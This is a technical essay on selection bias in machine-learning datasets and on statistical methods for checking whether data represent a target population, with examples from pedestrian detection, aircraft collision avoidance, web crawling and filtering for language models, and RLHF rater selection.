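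| In the target population | 70,000 | 30,000 | 30% |
| After recording, mostly in working hours | 42,000 | 3,000 | 6.7% |
| After deletion of dark and blurred images | 39,900 | 2,250 | 5.3% |
| After labelling by annotators | 38,000 | 2,000 | 5.0% |

The engineers can fill in the lower three rows with counts from their own files. They have to estimate the top row from other sources, such as traffic counts or travel surveys, because it includes pedestrians they never recorded. The quality of that estimate limits the conclusions they can draw from the table.

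Dividing the last row by the first gives each group's chance of selection, which is 54% by day, 6.7% at night and 40% overall. Dividing the overall chance by each group's chance gives the same importance weights as before, 0.40/0.067 = 6 for a night pedestrian and 0.40/0.54 = 0.74 for a daytime one. The flow table also shows that working hours account for nearly all of the imbalance, so later shifts would correct most of it, while a more lenient blur filter would barely change the proportions.

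The two later steps reduced the night share only from 6.7% to 5.0%, but they removed 1,000 of the 3,000 night pedestrians the cars had recorded, probably the hardest ones to see. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the 2,000 who remained and would miss 60% of the 1,000 removed. Its miss rate for all 3,000 is then 1,000/3,000, or 33%, and its overall miss rate on the road is 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 33% = 11.4% instead of 7.4%.

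Weighting cannot correct this error, because it counts each remaining night pedestrian six times, and the missing pedestrians are different from those that remain. Engineers can detect the problem if they keep a random sample of the images each filter discards, label it by hand and run the detector on it. A few hundred images would be enough to distinguish a 60% miss rate from a 20% one.

The table should also include steps that no one thought of as selection at the time, such as the choice of city, the decision to mount cameras only on new cars, and the end of a contract before winter.

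### Crashes that destroy their own records

Sometimes the event that makes a case important also keeps it out of the data. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations. One of them, a product owner who analyses data from vehicle fleets, said that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording hardware. The product owner's team could therefore study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood them, yet lack the "10% most important crashes, which is 95% of the fatal accidents".

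If these percentages are right, the dataset contains 90% of all crashes but only 5% of the fatal ones, so the share of fatal crashes in the data is one eighteenth of the true share. A model trained on these records would underestimate how often crashes are fatal, and a test on held-out records would not reveal the error.

The percentages come from one participant, and Gopinath and colleagues did not check them against crash records, but the mechanism is plausible whatever the exact numbers are. The researchers also recruited partly through professional networks, weighted their sample towards the car industry, and aimed to learn what problems practitioners face rather than how common those problems are.

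These records are missing not at random, as defined in the first section. Neither reweighting nor driving the fleet for longer can restore them, because each new crash of this severity would also destroy the car's recorder. The team needs a source that does not depend on the car's hardware, such as police reports or insurance claims. Even a count of fatal crashes from such a source would reveal the gap in a flow table, although it would not supply the missing sensor data.

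### Real frequencies or enough rare cases

Wiesbrock argues that once developers know the target frequencies, their data should match them. When a supplier promises 99.9% accuracy, the customer takes this to mean accuracy in the environment where the system will work, and only a test in which conditions occur as often as they do in that environment can measure it. He therefore criticises combinatorial testing, a common software technique that selects test cases to cover combinations of conditions without regard to how often they occur.

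The argument for over-sampling is that a sample drawn at real frequencies contains too few of the cases that matter most. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 walks along an unlit road in heavy rain. A representative test set of 10,000 pedestrians then contains about 20 such people. If the detector misses 20% of them, measuring that rate to within five percentage points (at 95% confidence) takes about 250 such cases, and a representative test set would need about 125,000 pedestrians to include that many.

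An accurate average can also hide a failure. In another of Wiesbrock's hypothetical examples, a train's detection system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group separately, which requires enough test cases from every group.

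Gopinath and colleagues found that practitioners in safety-critical work already judge a dataset's representativeness by whether it covers the situations in which the system must behave safely. One participant from industrial automation warned that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average".

Developers can often build a test set that gives both a precise miss rate for a smaller group and an accurate average for the target population. Suppose the engineers can test on 2,000 pedestrians. A test with real proportions has 1,400 by day and 600 at night. If they instead choose 1,000 of each, they get a more precise miss rate for night, and they can still calculate the average by weighting the two rates by 70% and 30%. In this example, the average also becomes more precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from the night cases and the test now has more of them. Its standard error,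 the typical size of its chance deviation, is 0.49 percentage points with equal numbers and 0.56 with real proportions.

The weighted average is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are accurate. If 40% of pedestrians actually appear at night, the true miss rate is 9.2%, but the engineers will still report 7.4%. A random sample of real driving would avoid this problem because it would include conditions at roughly their real frequencies, even conditions nobody thought to list. A sensible compromise is to keep one modest random sample to check the average and build larger test sets for the dangerous conditions.

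Training data supply examples to learn from and are not used for measurement, so the proportions of conditions in them need not match those on the road. Wiesbrock argues that training data should be representative too, because unbalanced data lead to systematic distortions. Shimodaira's result makes this argument strong for simple models but weaker for flexible ones, which mainly need enough examples of each condition. Half of the detector's training images could show night scenes without worsening its daytime performance, as long as it still had plenty of daytime images.

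Over-sampling in training also has limits. If developers add extra cases according to their label, as in the earlier case-control example, the model's probabilities will be wrong until someone corrects them for the true prevalence. Artificial examples may also add less information than the same number of real ones. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants pointed out that synthetic data generated from a few real samples cluster around those samples. Another used artificial scenarios to cover rare cases that would be difficult to observe. Both can be right, because variations on 20 photographs of wet roads mostly repeat them, but a simulation built from knowledge of how rain scatters light can produce conditions that the photographs don't show.

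### Deriving the target from the data

Writing a target description from scratch is difficult, so developers may be tempted to derive it from the data instead. Heyn and colleagues list "design domain depends on available data" among the problems their interviewees described. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have developed a formal method for deriving the domain from data, intended mainly for complex systems that experts don't know enough about to define the domain by hand.

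Their method treats every recorded operating condition as a point in a space whose dimensions are parameters such as speed and altitude. Each recorded point i has an affinity αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinities of all N points combine into a single score for any new condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The score is close to 1 if a condition x lies near at least one recorded point, or moderately near several, and close to 0 if it is far from all of them. A condition belongs to the domain if its score exceeds a threshold. The developers set this threshold using recorded conditions they held back, so that no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions, for example 10%, will fall outside the domain.

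Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. They already knew the correct domain, so they could check the result with a million test points for each part. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But at the 10% setting, it recognised only 59% of the points in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. They explain that large parts of the known domain contained no recorded states.

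So the derived description inherited the gaps in the data, and most applications would have no known domain to check it against. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain omits valid conditions that are absent from the data and includes unsafe conditions that are present. They present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

Frequencies raise the same problem. Wiesbrock notes that engineers can rebuild a probability model from labelled training data, which gives them a readable description of the dataset. If they used this description as the target, the comparison would be circular. In a model rebuilt from the pedestrian detector's first dataset, 5% of pedestrians would appear at night, and the dataset would match the model perfectly. At least the important frequencies must come from a source that the same selection did not affect.

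The only legitimate way to fit the target to the data is to restrict the use of the system. If the engineers have no images of snow, they can exclude snow from the operational design domain. The car must then recognise snow and hand over control or stop, because a restriction that exists only on paper makes the documents consistent but leaves pedestrians in the snow as unsafe as before. Christensen and colleagues suggest that their affinity score could serve as a monitor to detect such conditions.

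### Language models without a written target

A general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, has no single intended use. People ask it about tax law, chest pain and poetry, in many languages, and no list exists of all the conditions it is used in and how often each occurs. A hospital that uses such a model to answer patients' questions can still define its target population as the questions its patients ask. The model's developers cannot define a target population for every use, but they can trace how text and human judgements entered the training data.

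Selection begins with which websites allow copying. Many publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated programs, or crawlers, that may visit them, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely barred at least one AI crawler. Archived copies show that the share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

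This gap does not show that language models learn mostly from misinformation, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data or check whether crawlers obeyed the files. Developers may also hold licences for news articles or copies made before the rules changed. The researchers also tested whether sites refuse requests outright, and found a much smaller contrast. When their program identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block it. For another crawler name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

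The interest group Innovating for the Public Good reports a similar pattern in *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026). This is a press release for a study that the group published with PSG Consulting, a political consultancy run by the group's founder. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, did the research, which examined 27 crawlers and 153 American news and political outlets and found the strictest blocking among centre-left and highly factual outlets. Like the academic study, this one used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so any errors in those ratings would affect both results. Innovating for the Public Good also campaigns for AI regulation, which is a reason to give more weight to the academic study.

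After crawling the web, developers filter the text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed. A list of offensive words from the image company Shutterstock removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. But a quality filter that compares pages with a reference collection called OpenWebText removed more of the mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%).

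Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but their figures support this only for some filters. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Based on their percentages, the share would be about 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after the quality filter. Most of the imbalance was therefore already in the web pages. Their method counts only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database, so it cannot measure how filtering affects text by or about anyone else.

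Quality filters are circular in a similar way to a target population derived from the data. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. A filter that keeps pages resembling this collection applies those users' preferences to the rest of the web.

Language filters can remove dialects. A developer who wants English text typically keeps the pages that a classifier recognises as English, and the classifier may give a low score to a dialect that was rare in its own training data. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, is often under-represented in openly available training datasets. It also cites earlier evidence that the word list used to filter C4, a widely used dataset, disproportionately removed this variety.

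Outsiders can rarely complete a flow table for a commercial model. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that most developers did not release the code needed to reproduce their filtering. They also found that some reports, including those for DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, did not mention filtering harmful content from the training text.

The people who rate a model's answers are also a selected group. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, these raters compare or score answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that the raters would prefer. The field's open questions include who the raters are and how many are needed to represent a population, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

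*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raters are typically crowdworkers and that OpenAI chose raters for GPT-3 who agreed with each other at a high rate, 76%. This screening removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful people with minority opinions. It would then be selection on the outcome, because whether a rater's answers enter the dataset would depend on the answers themselves.

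The choice of raters can change the data considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from existing feedback data. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removal may well have improved the data, since inconsistent answers can reflect that a rater has no real opinion. But a developer who applies such a filter should still record it in the flow table, like any other filter.

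Published details about raters show how narrow a group can be. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 people compared answers to moral dilemmas written by humans and by language models. All had a university degree, 36 came from the United Kingdom or the United States, and none came from India, China or Latin America. The study used these ratings to evaluate models, not to train them, but they would be a poor guide to moral preferences worldwide.

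A narrow group does not always give biased answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters which of two actions was preferable in everyday situations, and found consistent preferences across nationality, age and gender. A different mix of nationalities would probably have changed these answers little. However, the paper did not break down the results by education or religion, and agreement about everyday behaviour may not extend to disputed moral or political questions.

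## Comparing the dataset with the target population

Once engineers have written down how often each kind of case occurs in the target population, they can measure how far the dataset departs from those frequencies. This requires *reference data*, independent information about the target population such as traffic counts, a census, a patient registry or a sample of unlabelled images from the roads where a self-driving car will drive. Engineers can find some gaps by searching the dataset alone, but they need reference data to check whether its frequencies match those of the target population.

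### One condition at a time

Suppose the engineers have added evening shifts, and 25% of the images in their enlarged dataset now show night scenes. The target is 30%. The standard tool for such a comparison is the chi-square goodness-of-fit test, which Karl Pearson published in 1900. It compares the number of images observed in each category with the number expected in a random sample from the target population:

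χ² = sum over all categories of (observed − expected)² / expected

With 1,000 images, the engineers observe 250 night scenes and expect 300, so χ² = 50²/300 + 50²/700 = 11.9. The probability of getting a value at least this large from a random sample of the target population is about 0.0006. This probability is the *p-value*, and by convention a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

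The same test on 100 images, also with 25% night scenes, gives a χ² of 1.19 and a p-value of 0.28. The shortage is just as severe, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from chance. With a very large dataset, the test can detect even a tiny difference. If 29.9% of a million images show night scenes, χ² is 4.76 and the p-value is about 0.03, so the test rejects the dataset even though its share of night scenes is only 0.1 percentage points below the target population's 30%.

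For two categories, the statistic simplifies to n × d² / (t(1 − t)), where n is the number of images, d the gap and t the target share. Any gap, however small, therefore becomes significant once n is large enough. Engineers need an *effect size*, which measures how big the difference is regardless of the number of images, and a tolerance set before they look at the data.

For a single share, the gap itself is an adequate effect size, and its consequences can determine the tolerance. With miss rates of 2% by day and 20% at night, every percentage point missing from the night share lowers the measured overall miss rate by 0.18 points. Engineers who can accept an error of 0.2 points in that rate need a night share within about 1.1 points of the target, or between 28.9% and 31.1%. They can then check whether a confidence interval for the night share lies inside this range:

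| Images | Night share | χ² | p-value | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 1.19 | 0.28 | 16.5% to 33.5% | Too little data to tell |
| 1,000 | 25% | 11.9 | 0.0006 | 22.3% to 27.7% | Outside the tolerance |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9% | 4.76 | 0.03 | 29.81% to 29.99% | Within the tolerance |

The p-value alone would have approved the first dataset and rejected the third.

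These calculations assume independent images, but frames from the same video are not independent. If the 1,000 images consist of 100 scenes with ten nearly identical frames each, they contain about as much evidence as 100 independent images. The engineers should then count scenes, which brings the statistic back to about 1.2.

### Combinations of conditions

A dataset can match the target on every single condition and still lack a dangerous combination. In the earlier example with 30% of pedestrians at night and 10% in rain, the engineers should find 30 rainy nights among 1,000 images if the two are independent. Their dataset could instead look like this:

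| | Expected | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 630 | 600 |
| Dry night | 270 | 300 |
| Rainy day | 70 | 100 |
| Rainy night | 30 | 0 |

The dataset has exactly the expected 300 night images and 100 rain images, so separate tests for night and rain both give χ² = 0. A test on the four combinations of day or night with rain or no rain gives χ² = 47.6, with a p-value below one in a billion.

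The engineers need reference data on the combinations to run this test. Traffic counts by hour and weather records from another source provide only the separate shares for night and rain, so the engineers would have to assume that the two are independent to arrive at the expected 30 rainy nights.

Ten conditions with four values each have too many combinations to check, but they form only 45 pairs with 16 combinations per pair, or 720 cells to check. A dataset that matches the target population on every pair can still lack a combination of three conditions, such as rainy nights on unlit roads. The chi-square test also becomes unreliable when the expected count in a cell is below about five, so testing a combination that occurs once in 500 images requires at least 2,500 images.

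Running many tests creates false alarms. At the 5% level, 45 independent tests on a perfectly representative dataset would produce at least one significant result about 90% of the time. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/45 ≈ 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real gaps harder to detect, so engineers should prioritize the combinations that matter for safety instead of testing every one.

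### A case from aircraft collision avoidance

The European aviation regulator expects developers to demonstrate that their data are representative. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for checking this. They applied it to 1.97 million rows of simulated data for two neural networks that help aircraft avoid each other, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning.

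In their procedure, engineers first assign a target distribution to each parameter. They should derive it from the first available source in this order: real operational data, representative simulations, a physically plausible assumption, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If none is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. In this demonstration, the researchers relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, they assumed that the time remaining until the aircraft are closest is evenly distributed, because a recording at a fixed rate contains the same number of rows for each second of the approach.

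The time to closest approach in the data did match an even distribution almost perfectly. Yet the chi-square test rejected it, with p-values many orders of magnitude below 0.05, however the researchers divided the range into bins. They therefore used two effect sizes instead. One is *Cramér's V*, which removes the influence of the sample size:

V = √(χ²/n)

The other is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, where P is a bin's share in the target distribution and Q its share in the data:

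D = sum over all bins of P × ln(P/Q)

Both measures are 0 for a perfect match. The researchers suggest rating a match good or better if V is below 0.20 and D is below 0.15, and a failure if V reaches 0.40 or D reaches 0.50. These thresholds are guidelines, not regulatory limits. The pedestrian dataset with 25% night images has V = 0.11 and D = 0.006, so it would comfortably rate good or better, although it misses the tolerance of 1.1 points calculated above. The original dataset, with 5% night images, has V = 0.55, which is a failure, and D = 0.32, which is "poor".

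Neither measure changes much when a rare condition is missing. Suppose a dataset matches the target population exactly, except that it lacks the one pedestrian in 500 who walks on an unlit road in heavy rain. Then V is about 0.04. D would be infinite, but Stefani and colleagues assign every empty bin a share of one in a million to keep it finite, which gives a D of about 0.013. Both values count as excellent. Stefani and colleagues therefore require at least one case in every bin before they consider V and D.

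| Parameter | Bins with data | D | V as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| *Horizontal system* | | | |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| Bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
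| Speed of the other aircraft | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass and four fail. Relative altitude shows that data can have high coverage without being representative. The data fill almost 90% of its bins, but most data points lie within 500 feet of zero, whereas the assumed target distribution is a broad bell curve that extends to 2,800 feet on either side.

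The researchers acknowledge that real encounters also concentrate at small altitude differences, so part of the mismatch probably comes from the target distribution they assumed. They recommend replacing it with distributions from air traffic surveillance data.

The reported values of V also look too small. For small differences, D is approximately V²/2, so a D of 0.0236 for the distance to the other aircraft implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the reported 0.0212. The horizontal system's time to closest approach shows the same factor. The paper's discussion describes V as also adjusted for the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins), and dividing by √99 would explain the factor of ten. If this is the reason, the V for relative altitude would be about 1.7 by the formula above, a clear failure, whereas the paper reports a "good" match. Parameters with empty bins fail anyway, so their overall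 verdicts would barely change, but anyone who adopts the thresholds should first check which version of V they are using.

The procedure tests each parameter separately, so it would not detect the missing rainy nights in the earlier example. The researchers leave combinations of parameters to a separate completeness check. They also concede that one case per bin is a minimal requirement and propose calculating how many cases each bin needs.

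### When the target itself is uncertain

The comparison so far treats the 30% target as exact, but such targets usually come from limited surveys. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) therefore report representativeness as an interval in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*.

Their method starts with a prior estimate yₖ of how often each category k occurs, based on expert opinion or published statistics. They combine it with observations from the target population. If nₖ of n observations fall into category k, the updated estimate of its frequency is

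(n₀ × yₖ + nₖ) / (n₀ + n)

The prior strength n₀ is the number of observations that the prior estimate counts as. Because nobody knows exactly how far to trust the prior, the method uses a range of values for n₀ and calculates the distance between dataset and target at both ends of the range. One of the measures it uses is again the total variation distance. For categorical data, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share in the dataset and its share in the target. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of categories.

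In the paper's numerical example, weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed have two values each, which makes 32 categories. The dataset consists of 1,600 artificial driving scenarios that deliberately over-represent difficult conditions such as bad weather and night. The prior strength ranges from 5 to 20:

| Prior strength n₀ | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0023 |
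| 20 | 0.0045 |

The result is an interval from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and the researchers conclude that the scenarios are highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

That conclusion is doubtful. In the paper, bad weather has a prior frequency of 30% but makes up about 38% of the scenarios, so the distance between the scenarios and the prior is at least 0.08. The distance between the dataset and the estimated target could fall below 0.005 only if the observations moved the estimate almost all the way from the prior to the dataset. The paper gives no separate observations from real roads. If the 1,600 scenarios served as the observations, the distance would be proportional to n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) and would grow by a factor of 3.96 between n₀ = 5 and n₀ = 20. The reported distances grow by the same factor, so the example seems to compare the dataset largely with itself.

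The method is still useful with independent observations. Suppose experts expected 35% of pedestrians to be out at night, and a survey of 200 pedestrians finds 60 who are. With a prior strength of 5, the estimated night share is (1.75 + 60)/205 = 30.1%, and with 20 it is (7 + 60)/220 = 30.5%. Night images make up 25% of the dataset, which is 5.1 to 5.5 percentage points below these estimates.

This interval is still too narrow, because it reflects only uncertainty about the prior. A survey of 200 people has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, so the dataset's share of night images could be anywhere from one point too high to 12 points too low. Engineers should include this error in the interval they report by using the full updated distribution, not just its average.

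### Images and text

Counting categories can reveal differences only in conditions that someone has listed and labelled. To find other differences, developers can compare the raw images or texts, without labels, with those in a sample from the target population. This comparison cannot use a table of combinations, because a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains more than 12,000 colour values.

One approach is the *classifier two-sample test*, which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes. Engineers take equal numbers of images from the dataset and the target population and label each image with its source. They shuffle the images and split them into two parts. They train a model on the first part to predict the source, and measure its accuracy on the second. They then compare this accuracy with 50%, the accuracy they would expect if the sources were identical and the model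 could only guess.

If the sources are identical, the accuracy on m test images varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(1/(4m)), or 1.6 points for 1,000 images. An accuracy above 52.6% is then significant at the 5% level.

Accuracy also measures the size of the difference, because the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance between the dataset and the target population. A classifier that recognised only day and night could reach 62.5% on the original pedestrian dataset, where the two night shares are 5% and 30%. On the enlarged dataset it could reach only 52.5%, so a test with 1,000 images would detect the five-point gap slightly less than half the time. The chi-square test detected the same gap easily because someone had already labelled the images as day or night and supplied the target share.

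A statistically significant accuracy may still be trivial. *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (2014) makes this point about neuroscience, where a true accuracy of 51% can differ significantly from chance. With about 6,800 test images, an accuracy of 51% would be significant but would show a difference of only about two percentage points.

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, also found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detected differences less often than dedicated statistical tests did. The likely causes they list include inefficient use of data and that accuracy changes only in steps, because a confident correct answer counts the same as a lucky one.

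*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, avoids the classifier. It uses a *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two images, typically close to 1 for near-identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Engineers calculate three averages:

MMD² = average similarity within the dataset + average similarity within the target sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) adds the average similarity of images within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity across the samples. If both samples come from the same population, images are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to 0. For example, a crude kernel, the function that measures similarity, could give 1 when two images are both from the day or both from the night, and 0 otherwise. If 25% of the dataset and 30% of the target sample are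 night images, the average similarity is 0.625 within the dataset, 0.58 within the target sample and 0.60 across the two, so MMD² = 0.625 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.005.

To decide whether an MMD² of 0.005 could be due to chance, engineers pool the images, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate MMD². They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² of at least 0.005.

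The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can find. A kernel that compares images pixel by pixel may miss a shortage of pedestrians with umbrellas, because two photographs of umbrellas can have very different pixels. Newer tests therefore use a kernel learned by a neural network, or combine several kernels. For text, developers usually first use a language model to convert each document into a list of numbers, and the test can find only differences that this conversion preserves.

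The dataset is usually much larger than the sample from the target population. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) adapts MMD to samples of unequal size, so engineers do not have to discard the extra data, and reports that using all available images improves detection.

MMD tests can also include a tolerance. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales MMD so that developers can test whether the difference exceeds a chosen amount, not just whether it exceeds zero. Choosing a tolerance for MMD is harder than choosing one for the share of night-time examples, because MMD has no obvious relation to how many pedestrians a system misses.

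### How reliably the tests detect a difference

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the first broad comparison of tests for images in *Failing Loudly*. They altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class.

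The best method overall reused a model trained for the original task. It ran both samples through the model, used a separate test to compare the predicted probabilities for each class, and applied the Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images from the altered source and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell the sources apart detected 21% with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

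Removing images of one class is the alteration closest to selection bias, and it was one of the hardest to detect. The best method detected it 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. A dataset can therefore have too few examples of one kind even when a general test on hundreds of images detects no difference.

Newer studies often compare CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected later for the same task. This is a realistic case, because nobody altered the images and any difference comes from how the two groups of researchers selected them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, measured how often eight tests detected the difference at the 5% level:

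| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| Zero-flow test (two versions) | 99.8% and 99.5% |
| MMD-FUSE, which combines several kernels | 94.0% |
| MMDagg, which also combines kernels | 86.0% |
| MMD with a kernel learned by a neural network | 83.3% |
| Automated machine-learning test | 78.4% |
| Classifier two-sample tests (two versions) | 43.3% and 40.1% |

The paper's own zero-flow test pairs each dataset image with a target image, blends the two in random proportions, and trains a network to predict from the blend how the target image differs from the dataset image. If the two sources are identical, swapping the images makes no difference, so the correct prediction is zero. The test then checks on new pairs whether the predictions agree with the actual differences more often than they would by chance.

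Researchers who propose a new test have an incentive to choose benchmarks on which it does well, and the ranking of tests can change with the data. Wang and colleagues also compared real CIFAR-10 photographs with images from four generative models, using 1,000 images from each source. The stronger version of their test had the highest power for three generators, but for the fourth, MeanFlow, its power was 59.6%, compared with 79.0% for MMD-FUSE. *DUAL* (2025), another test that combines kernels, outperformed MMD-FUSE on its authors' benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues did not include it.

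*AutoSciDACT* (2025), using a different method, also found a clear difference between CIFAR-10 and the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1. The difference between CIFAR-10 and images from a generative model trained on it was much smaller, about 2.3 standard deviations. Developers who enlarge a dataset with synthetic images should therefore compare the result with fresh data from the target population, because similarity to the original dataset may only mean that the synthetic images have copied its bias.

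The experiments with generated images also show that a negative result is weak evidence that two sets of data match. For one generator, ScoreSDE, the best of the eight tests detected the difference in only 32.3% of trials. Tests on small samples can also miss ordinary image defects. *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (2026) reports that with 100 images per source, a classifier test detected heavy artificial snow fairly reliably but detected compression and blur less reliably.

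### When the comparison misleads

A powerful test also finds differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's official training and test sets differ significantly, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. They found no harm to the model's accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a model on photographs of objects from half of the viewing angles and tested it on photographs from the other half. The statistical tests detected the change, but the model remained accurate.

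If the pedestrian detector's reference images come from a newer camera, a classifier could tell them from the training images almost perfectly by their sensor noise, and the engineers would learn nothing about the share of night scenes. They should use the same camera and file format for both samples where they can. They should also look at the images that the classifier assigns to the target population with the most confidence, as Rabanser and colleagues did. If these are mostly dark streets, the engineers have found a relevant gap. If they look ordinary, the classifier may be detecting a technical difference between the samples.

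A more dangerous error is to match the dataset to biased reference data. Suppose the night target comes from automatic cameras that count pedestrians and, like the detector, miss people in the dark. The cameras might give a night share of 25% when the true share is 30%, and the enlarged dataset would match the wrong figure exactly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset and the estimate of the target often come from the same limited real-world data, which can conceal shared biases. A second source with different weaknesses, such as a household travel survey, would help reveal the error. Wiesbrock similarly recommends checking a probability model of the operating domain against empirical statistics, including the dependencies the model assumes between conditions.

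A dataset can also match the target population on every measured variable and still differ from it on others. Suppose the engineers raise the night share to 30% but keep the filter that deletes dark and blurred images. Night, rain and road type could all match the target, yet the dataset would still lack the night pedestrians who are hardest to see. A test on the raw images could reveal the gap only if the engineers had not applied the same filter to the reference sample.

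Some selection does not change the distribution of the inputs. In the earlier example of patients too ill to attend a follow-up visit, the remaining patients may still match a registry on every input, so the comparison would not reveal the selection.

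## Searching a dataset for gaps and misleading cues

Good reference data are often unavailable, but engineers can still learn a lot from the dataset itself before they train a model for use. They can count the combinations of conditions that never occur in it and look for cues that predict the label only because of how the cases were collected.

### Counting empty combinations

Conventional safety testing concentrates on code. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, note that tests of life-critical aviation software must exercise the conditions and decisions in the program, but that this criterion doesn't fit neural networks, where the input is what matters. They add that accidents involve several conditions at once, and mention a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. A dataset with many white trucks and many bright skies may still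 lack a white truck in front of a bright sky, a gap like the rainy nights in the previous section.

*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of possible combinations that occur in a dataset. For example, four conditions might have three values each: light (day, dusk, night), weather (dry, rain, fog), road (city, suburb, countryside) and the pedestrian's distance (near, medium, far). There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 54 pairs. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations of all four conditions.

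To find the empty pairs, the engineers make six tables, one for each choice of two conditions. For the 40,000 pedestrians in the first dataset, the table for light and weather might look like this, with dusk now separate from day:

| | Dry | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 33,000 | 2,800 | 200 |
| Dusk | 1,880 | 120 | 0 |
| Night | 1,985 | 15 | 0 |

Two cells are empty. If the other five tables have three more empty cells between them, the dataset covers 49 of the 54 pairs, or 91%. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the general definition for combinations of t conditions:

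coverage = (t-way combinations that occur in the dataset) / (t-way combinations that are possible)

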